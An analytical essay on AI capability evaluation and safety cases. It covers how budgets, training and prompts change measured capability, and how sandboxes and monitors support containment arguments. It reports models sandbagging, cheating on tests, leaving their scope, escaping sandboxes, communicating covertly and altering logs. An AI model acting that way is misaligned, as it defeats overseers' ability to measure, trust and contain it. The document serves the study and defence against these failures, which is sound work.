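An agent can follow the rules of a test and still do less than it could, and its log may not show this. Because evaluators can't observe full effort directly, they can only change something that might be holding the agent back, such as its budget, training or instructions, and run the test again. A higher score means the first was not the agent's limit, but something else may still be holding the agent back if the score doesn't rise.

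### Larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Older models improved with the larger budgets, but models released in November 2025 improved more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

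Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so b would be about 5.4 points. If the line continued, the model would reach 35% at 100 million tokens and 53% at a billion.

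The line has to level off eventually, since no success rate can pass 100%, but results up to 50 million tokens don't show where. A model that levels off at 32% and one that goes on to 53% could have the same curve over the range the evaluator measured. A curve that is still rising at the largest budget therefore gives a lower bound but no upper bound. Similarly, sixty straight failures at 2 million tokens put an upper bound on the success rate at that budget, but not at 50 million.

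Even a flat curve can mislead when it comes from one hard task, because an agent that needs 30 million tokens to finish will score zero at every smaller budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model succeeded on The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. It also found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. By that rule, a 200-hour attack would need at least 150 to 300 million tokens, and failures at 50 million would not show whether an agent could complete it with a larger budget. The rule is approximate, because tasks of the same length vary a lot.

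The token budget also changes the measured time horizon. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI still uses the smaller budget for horizon estimates, because without it the models pass so many tasks that no horizon can be calculated. A horizon measured under such a cap is fair for comparing models but is a poor safety limit. On two cyber ranges, AISI found no plateau in performance even at 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator.

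On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it works. A success rate that stays flat while the budget grows many times over is reasonable evidence of a ceiling for the model in that harness. A better harness might still raise that ceiling, and AISI could not separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

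At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so many attackers could afford a larger budget. Irregular proposes choosing budgets by cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This should fall at first, as more runs get far enough to succeed, and rise once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. Stopping near the minimum makes sense for estimating the typical cost of an attack. But it is too early to set an upper bound on capability, because the hardest tasks may need more tokens and an attacker who wants one particular target may accept a higher cost per success.

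### Further training

More tokens don't help if the model is holding back, and Astra usually managed to underperform undetected when OpenAI told it to. Training might overcome this, but an evaluator who trains a model and sees no improvement can't tell whether it had nothing to hide or the training failed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, dealt with this problem by hiding a skill themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password reveals the true level, so an experimenter can try to recover the skill without it and see how much comes back:

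recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised the score above the weaker model's own, but often left it far below the score reached with the password. This is a problem for evaluating models that may be better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

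Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It often worked, but it depended on the locked model sometimes getting an answer right. In one of their methods, each round generates 640 answers and trains the model on the best 64. If one answer in 100 is right, nearly every round includes a right answer, but if only one in 10,000 is right, about 94% of rounds include none. In the experiments, reinforcement learning did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics. A dangerous task with many steps could have the same problem, since an agent might never complete it by chance.

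AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI made the test harder by turning it into a contest. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which hid skills, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified one of the five models correctly without training them and two with training, so it could not reliably detect sandbagging.

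Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training either sandbagging model on one correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance on that task. For one of the models, the investigators found this only after the game, because the second team ran out of time to train it on hacking tasks.

Training on a different task worked less reliably. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task, and a demonstration of one kind usually improved the others. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. A demonstration of a reasoning task improved its reasoning by 7 percentage points but did not improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover the hidden skills either. Evaluators therefore need demonstrations of the dangerous task or of something very close to it.

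Training can teach a skill as well as reveal it. The password raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by 13 points, but training on the single demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270%, so at least 22 of those points came from something other than the skill the password unlocked. Models that weren't hiding any skill also improved, by 10 points in some cases. The clearest example of teaching was tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest, which may have inflated the gains slightly through luck.

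Accidentally teaching a model the task during training is mostly harmless when the goal is an upper bound on its capability. If the model still fails after training that could have taught it the task, its failure is stronger evidence of a limit. The trained score overstates what the original model could do unaided, so it is a poor lower bound.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance in 11 password-locked models by changing their internal activity to match an honest reference. A correction fitted on school science questions also restored hazardous knowledge, so an evaluator would not need to demonstrate the dangerous task. But the right correction depended on how the model had come to sandbag, and an evaluator wouldn't know this about an unfamiliar model.

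Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to resist reinforcement learning by underperforming selectively. The models hid their skills in biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related ones. To an evaluator, this deliberate underperformance can look much like the failure in mathematics, where the model lacked the ability, because in both cases the model succeeds too rarely for training to reinforce success.

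All of these models hid skills because they were trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might be harder to draw out the skills of a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Many of the tests also had clear right answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies the harder case of a model that checks code for security flaws but withholds the ones that are difficult to find. A reviewer without a complete list of the flaws can't easily tell that the report is incomplete.

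Reinforcement learning can also teach models to cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to exploit loopholes in their coding tasks during training. Forbidding this in the prompt delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. Training a model on a test with loopholes may therefore raise its score without drawing out any more skill.

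### Different instructions

Changing the instructions takes much less effort than training, and it sometimes has a large effect. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat. The original prompts made clear that the agent should work honestly but mostly did not forbid the shortcut. The researchers also tried two versions with an added sentence, either an instruction for the agent to do its own work or "Don't cheat!"

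| Model | Original prompt | "Do your own work" | "Don't cheat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 37% | 22% | 17% |

Astra's results are consistent with those from AISI's simulation, where an explicit limit also made a large difference. Gemini cheated slightly more when told to do its own work.

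*BAITBENCH* found that a rule reduced cheating slightly. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose cheating rate fell by 24 percentage points, while four of the seven models showed no significant change. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Failure to notice the problem doesn't explain these results well, because six of the seven models showed in most of their cheating runs that they had recognised it.

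Instructions can also encourage cheating by accident. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 7% of agents working alone broke a rule against writing code to fit a faulty test. When the prompt also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) broke it. An agent could take this seemingly neutral description of the scoring as permission.

None of these rates measures whether an instruction also changes how much an agent can do honestly. CheatBench could not have measured this on several of its tasks, because honest work could not pass. In a jigsaw task, for example, the checker accepted a planted number and rejected the true count of the pieces.

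Two studies do measure both. In dreadnode's study, a plain rule reduced cheating and raised the number of clean passes. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 coding tasks with an impossible test and 30 ordinary ones, adding a single sentence to the prompt each time.

| Added sentence | Cheated, of 60 impossible tasks | Passed, of 30 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
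| An AI reviewer will check for cheating | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work | 6 | 28 |
| The session is recorded | 6 | 29 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 | 28 |

The sentence that mentioned no observer worked best, so the risk of being caught is probably not the whole explanation. When Ghosh repeated two of the conditions, he got 24 cheats with the baseline and 6 with the recording notice.

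These results are encouraging about cheating, but they are weak evidence that the added sentences don't lower the model's success rate when it works honestly. By Wilson's formula, 28 passes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 79%. The tasks were also easy for Sonnet, which passed 29 of them without any added sentence. An instruction that made the model too cautious would be more likely to show its effect on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, which are the tasks that matter for an upper bound.

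Permission to report failure has been tested even less on this point. In a pilot with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh forbade changes to the tests and told the model to say so if they could not all pass. It reported failure in all 12 runs. In 12 runs without the second instruction, half of which also put more pressure on the model to finish, it reported failure in 8. But every task in the pilot was impossible, so giving up was always correct. On a task that is hard but possible, the same permission might lead an agent to stop when it could have succeeded.

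A better experiment would use hard tasks with known solutions, each paired with an impossible version. The evaluator would randomly assign agents no rule, a ban on shortcuts, permission to report a task as impossible, or both the ban and the permission. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses a suitable form of permission, in which the agent may leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict in its report. The evaluator would count honest passes, cheating, ordinary failures and reports of impossibility. If an agent gave up on a solvable task, the evaluator would run it again without the permission to help determine whether it could have solved the task.

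This takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in honest success from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 independent runs per instruction. At AISI's average of $10 a run, each instruction would cost about $12,500, which a large laboratory or a government institute could easily afford.

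### Persistence and restraint

An agent that keeps working has more chances to find the solution, but also to leave its scope. In ExploitGym, agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks. The older models discovered fewer of the planted clues, as a less persistent agent would, but they also acted on fewer of those they found. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in cheating to persistence alone.

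In Ghosh's results, by contrast, the typical cheat came on the fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the shortcut before running any test. A series of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. Making Sonnet stop sooner would have prevented little of this cheating, at least on short tasks where the agent can see immediately that a test is wrong.

Suppose that while an agent works, it solves the task at rate a, leaves its scope at rate b and gives up at rate s, and that whichever happens first ends the run. With no limit on the budget,

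share solved = a / (a + b + s)

share out of scope = b / (a + b + s)

The invented rates below show why the kind of restraint matters.

| Agent | a | b | s | Solved | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Gives up early | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Persistent, respects scope | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 65% | 3% |

An agent that gives up early is safer to test, but its score leaves out more than half of what the persistent agent can solve. An agent that respects scope is safer still, and its honest score rises because effort that would have gone into shortcuts goes into the task. Dreadnode's plain rule seems to have had this second effect. Developers who want both safety and informative scores should therefore train agents to respect limits, and be wary of training them to quit. In practice the two are hard to separate, since an agent unsure whether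 a promising step is allowed may stop.

The restrained model's score is the relevant one for ordinary use, because that is the model users receive. This holds only if the test allows for users who tell the agent to keep going or pay for a larger budget.

The reply fails if somebody steals the weights or removes the safeguards. A thief can train the model further, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a little training undid a model's safety training. A single demonstration also unlocked the sandbagging models in AISI's contest. Trained restraint could be harder to remove than a password lock, but a developer has no good reason to count on that. The password tests also cover only part of this threat. Greenblatt and colleagues define a hidden capability as one that some reasonable prompt would reveal, but a thief could also teach the model skills that no prompt would have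 drawn out.

Evaluators therefore need to test a less restrained version of the model, with further training and a large budget, to set an upper bound that covers theft. That version is also the most dangerous to run. The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a similar test, which used a persistent model and no cyber classifiers.

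## Safety cases that rest on sandboxed tests

When a developer tests a less restrained version of a model, it relies on the sandbox to keep outsiders safe during the test and to produce results good enough to show what the model cannot do. A safety case needs a separate argument for each, and in 2026 agents that acted outside the scope of their tests undermined both.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

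*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers should keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service, so an incident months after the tests can be a reason to reconsider it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking, divided into claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too broad to test, so arguments break it down into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence such as a test score or an expert's opinion.

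Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for example by listing the attacks that matter and arguing that the model makes none of them much easier. This needs a side-claim that the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, a developer can't let a model attack a power company, so it claims instead that the model is bad at finding flaws in a set of test programs. The side-claim here is that the test programs are enough like the power company's software. They also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false despite its evidence.

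A safety case can also rest on the claim that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm (a control argument) or that the model could do harm but won't (a trustworthiness argument).

### From a risk model to a margin

The template starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with technical training but no hacking expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers test the easiest dangerous attacks first, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

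Next, the developer picks proxy tasks. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set a pass mark, evaluators need to know, ideally from an experiment, how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. One defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

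To elicit a model's capabilities, evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. They also use training to guard against sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag, but that judgement is now out of date because GPT-6 Astra has succeeded in underperforming when instructed to. The evaluators then compare the results with the pass mark, and independent reviewers check the transcripts for errors.

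Finally, the safety case needs a margin, because attackers may have data or methods that the evaluators lack. In a hypothetical example, apprentices solve 40 of 100 challenges on their own, non-experts solve 10, and non-experts using the model solve 18. If the developer sets the limit at 20, half the apprentices' score, the model passes. Even if better elicitation later doubled the score with the model to 36, it would still be below the apprentices' 40. An increase as large as GPT-4 Turbo's, from 5% to 71%, would far exceed that margin.

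The template includes no argument that a model is incapable of attacks of an unknown kind. For those it relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model. It acknowledges that harm could outpace the monitoring and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. It also leaves models that act on their own to later research, although no human attacker directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketched a simpler inability case, did not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

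### What defeats each premise, and what repairs it

The Effort premise fails when an agent uses its budget on something other than the task. The template assumes without evidence that only weak elicitation or sandbagging can make a test understate a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests a third cause, since an agent with excellent tools may be trying very hard to find the answer key instead of doing the task. Evaluators can repair the premise by closing the shortcut, rerunning the test on tasks they know to be solvable, and training the model on similar tasks.

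Scoring fails when agents pass by improper routes or reviewers reject honest passes. A cautious repair is to count every doubtful run as a success, which must include failed runs in which the agent looked for a shortcut. If the model still falls below the limit, nobody has to work out which runs were honest. This method works only when the model is otherwise well below the limit. For Sol, counting just the cheating runs as successes gave a horizon of more than 270 hours, which is too high to rule anything out.

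An agent undermines Coverage when it succeeds at something the tasks leave out, as OpenAI's agents did when they failed exploit tasks but broke into a company. Testing the easiest attacks first does not solve this, because a model's abilities can be uneven. For example, Sol solved a slightly larger share of Irregular's Hard challenges than of its Easy ones. Evaluators can add the missing routes to the tests, for example by including staff and suppliers in a simulated company. They should also record every out-of-scope success in the safety case, since it shows something the model can do.

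A test of lone agents fails the Conditions premise if attackers can run agents in groups, and an offline test fails it if internet access would help the agents. Evaluators can test agents in groups and simulate the internet. If they can do neither safely, the developer has to narrow its claim to what a single agent can do offline.

Agents undermine a sandboxed test's records when they leave notes for one another or alter their logs. The safety case therefore has to show that separate runs share nothing an agent can write to, and that a system the agents can't reach produces the logs. If the agents are online, the safety case also has to cover public websites, because AISI's agents communicated through GitHub.

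### Confidence in all five premises

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that developers could give claims probabilities and carry these through the structure. If the five premises are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, then

P(all five hold) = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If confidence in one of them falls to 60%,

P(all five hold) = 0.95⁴ × 0.60 ≈ 49%

To be 95% sure of all five, a developer would have to be about 99% sure of each.

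The five premises are probably not independent, because one capable model can defeat several at once, as OpenAI's agents did in ExploitGym. Premises that tend to fail together also tend to hold together, so the chance that all five hold could be as high as 95%, rather than 77%. But if evaluators discover that one premise has failed, the others are more likely to have failed too.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is the kind that readily leaves its scope. For a model of that kind, each premise has a 60% chance of holding, and for any other model about 98.9%. Each premise is then 95% likely overall, as before, and all five hold with a probability of about 86%. Now reviewers find that the model has been cheating, so Scoring has failed. The probability that the model readily leaves its scope rises from 10% to

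(0.1 × 0.4) / 0.05 = 80%

Suppose the evaluators then fully repair Scoring by closing the loophole. If the premises were independent, the probability that the other four all hold would be 81%. In this example, it is only about 29%. An evaluator who finds one failed premise therefore has to recheck the others.

A backup is also less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. Reviewers use logs to catch cheating, so Records acts as a backup for Scoring. If each fails independently 5% of the time, both fail in one case in 400. But if any agent that cheats also edits the log that would expose it, both could fail in one case in 20.

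### When an inability argument is still enough

Even if a premise is false, the model may lack the capability anyway. If J is the probability that all five premises hold, and u is the probability that the model lacks the capability even if one of them fails, then

P(the model lacks the capability) = J + (1 − J) × u

This is slightly generous because it treats the conclusion as certain whenever the premises hold. The value of u depends on how far the model falls below the threshold.

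| Distance below the threshold | u | If J is 77% | If J is 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 99% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Moderate | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Small | 50% | 89% | 74% |

For a model far below the threshold, seriously weakening one premise barely changes the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and it doesn't depend on filters or on the model behaving well. Dropping it for every weak model would add work and improve safety very little.

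The value of u has to come from evidence other than the tests whose premises are in doubt, such as the model's performance in everyday work or a comparison with earlier models.

Anthropic relies heavily on such comparisons. The *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. It concluded overall that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic added that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

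A claim that one model is less capable than another is easier to support than a limit on capability, because evaluators only need to rank the two models under the same conditions. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger at one dangerous skill, and the ranking can mislead if one model cheats more. Any mistake in the older model's safety case also carries over to the newer model's. If Anthropic learned that it had underestimated Fable 5, it would have to reconsider its finding about Opus 5.

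A developer eventually needs direct evidence about its most capable model. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the next autonomy threshold. With an experimental harness, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on one task, far above the task's threshold of 100. The post argues that Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on qualitative impressions. Staff who use a model every day can notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, and an agent can't raise their opinion of it by finding an answer key. But they see only what the model does for them, and they are judging their own employer's product.

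Ordinary use can also reveal dangers that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures before restoring it.

Barnett and Thiergart would object that a low score doesn't show that a model is far below the threshold. The model might be partly competent at several components of a dangerous task, or fall just short on all of them, and learn the rest from what it reads while working. Training the model on demonstrations doesn't rule this out, because nobody can demonstrate a skill that no person has. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that a model might later gain abilities by using newer models as tools. It calls evaluation necessary but not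 sufficient, and warns against trusting it too much.

These objections defeat a limit that rests on test scores alone. Barnett and Thiergart write that failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence "on its own", which allows for the other evidence behind u. If a model also fails at simple components after training, does badly in everyday work and is no better than models that people have used for months, a large hidden capability is unlikely. Near the threshold, that extra evidence is no longer available, and the developer needs a control or trustworthiness argument instead. OpenAI made that change for Astra's hacking when it treated the Critical threshold as reached.

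A developer assessing misuse can help its evaluators outdo human attackers by giving them advantages that outsiders lack, such as permission to train the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights. An inability argument about misuse may therefore depend on the developer's computer security, including the sandbox.

### The circle between inability and containment

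Sandboxed testing has to support two claims:

- *Inability*: the model cannot do the dangerous thing.
- *Containment*: testing or training the model is safe, because the sandbox holds.

Under the template, containment is a control argument because the sandbox is a safeguard. It has to hold before the inability test begins, because a capable model could do harm during the test. Barnett and Thiergart warn that even training a model that might act on its own could lead to a loss of control, so an evaluation after training may come too late.

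A safety case is circular if its evidence that the sandbox is secure comes from tests that are reliable only if the sandbox is secure. Suppose a developer thinks its sandbox is safe because the model isn't good enough at hacking to escape. Its evidence is that the model has done badly on hacking tests in that sandbox and has never been seen to escape. But those results show inability only if the sandbox kept the runs separate and the logs accurate, and a model able to escape might have broken that separation and altered the logs.

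A clean record can be very weak evidence. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model could escape. A model that can't escape always leaves a clean record. One that can does so 80% of the time, either because it has no reason to try or because nobody notices. After a clean record, the probability that the model can escape is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 17%

The suspicion has hardly changed. Now suppose the developer instructs the model to escape, and monitors outside the sandbox would catch 90% of the models that could. If they see no escape, the same calculation gives

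(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2%

The second test is much more informative, but only if the developer has a reason other than the model's earlier good record to believe the 90% figure. The test also has to be safe to run, because the developer is asking the model to attack the barrier that protects everyone else.

### Breaking the circle

Independent security testing provides evidence about the sandbox that does not depend on the tested model's effort or honesty. The developer can give security specialists the design documents and full control of the machine inside the sandbox from the start. If they still can't get out, the developer no longer has to argue that the model couldn't have taken over that machine. Their failure is therefore more informative than that of an agent that starts with ordinary permissions.

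Evidence that testers found no route out of the sandbox still has some of the weaknesses of an inability argument, because they may miss a route that a more capable model would find. The testers' advantages have to be large enough to make up for that, and somebody has to repeat the test whenever the sandbox changes.

Physical isolation removes the need to estimate hacking skill, at least for attacks through a network. An inspector can confirm, without knowing what the model can do, that no cable or radio link connects the test machines to anything else. The developer also has to account for everything people carry in or out, such as software or results. Isolation makes containment easier to defend, but it doesn't change Effort or Scoring and makes Conditions harder to satisfy.

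Many environments that developers describe as isolated are isolated only if they are configured correctly. According to OpenAI, a research model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The network isolation had looked sound until the model found the gap. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

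OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and isolates them further with virtual machines and network barriers. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents that are off limits to them.

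OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these agents found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Each discovery is valuable because it identifies a hole that the company can close. But once the agents stop finding holes, concluding that none remain is another inability argument. The agents might have given up or held back, and the next model might be better at finding them. OpenAI can reduce the risk by testing the barrier often during training, so that each new version is only slightly more capable than the last one tested. It still needs human testers and physical checks to provide evidence that does not come from the models.

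### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, a week after the DNS incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

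The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes recommendations for each:

- For alignment training, developers should repair tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested.
- For containment, they should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model still in training, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them.
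- For monitoring, they should catch nearly all misaligned actions as they happen and be able to pause a run automatically.

None of these requires the developer to show that the model is incapable of harm. The case rests on trustworthiness and control, which suits a company that can no longer rule out dangerous hacking skills. The containment claim therefore must not depend on the model's inability either. OpenAI wants a safety analysis before a model in training attacks the sandbox. If that analysis relied on the model's past failure to escape, the argument would be circular again.

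For monitoring, a safety case has to show that

time to detect + time to stop < time the agent needs to do serious harm

In November, OpenAI reported that it could stop further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, far less than the roughly 13 hours its agents took to get from one Hugging Face server process to administrator-level access. Detecting such activity is likely to be harder than stopping it. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert in July, but the activity had begun three days before.

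The proposal also includes a search for defeaters. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone other than the safety case's author looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

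These rules address a weakness that better testing cannot remove, which is that the people who want to continue a run also write the case for continuing it. But the leaders who hold the vetoes work for the same company, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the proposal would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice.

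In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi argues that the assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

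By 1 December, OpenAI had gone further and proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Measuring perplexity avoids many of the problems with long-horizon tests because an agent has no task to cheat on and no sandbox to leave. But perplexity is a much less direct measure of danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, which come from its internal code.

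For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safety case to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.
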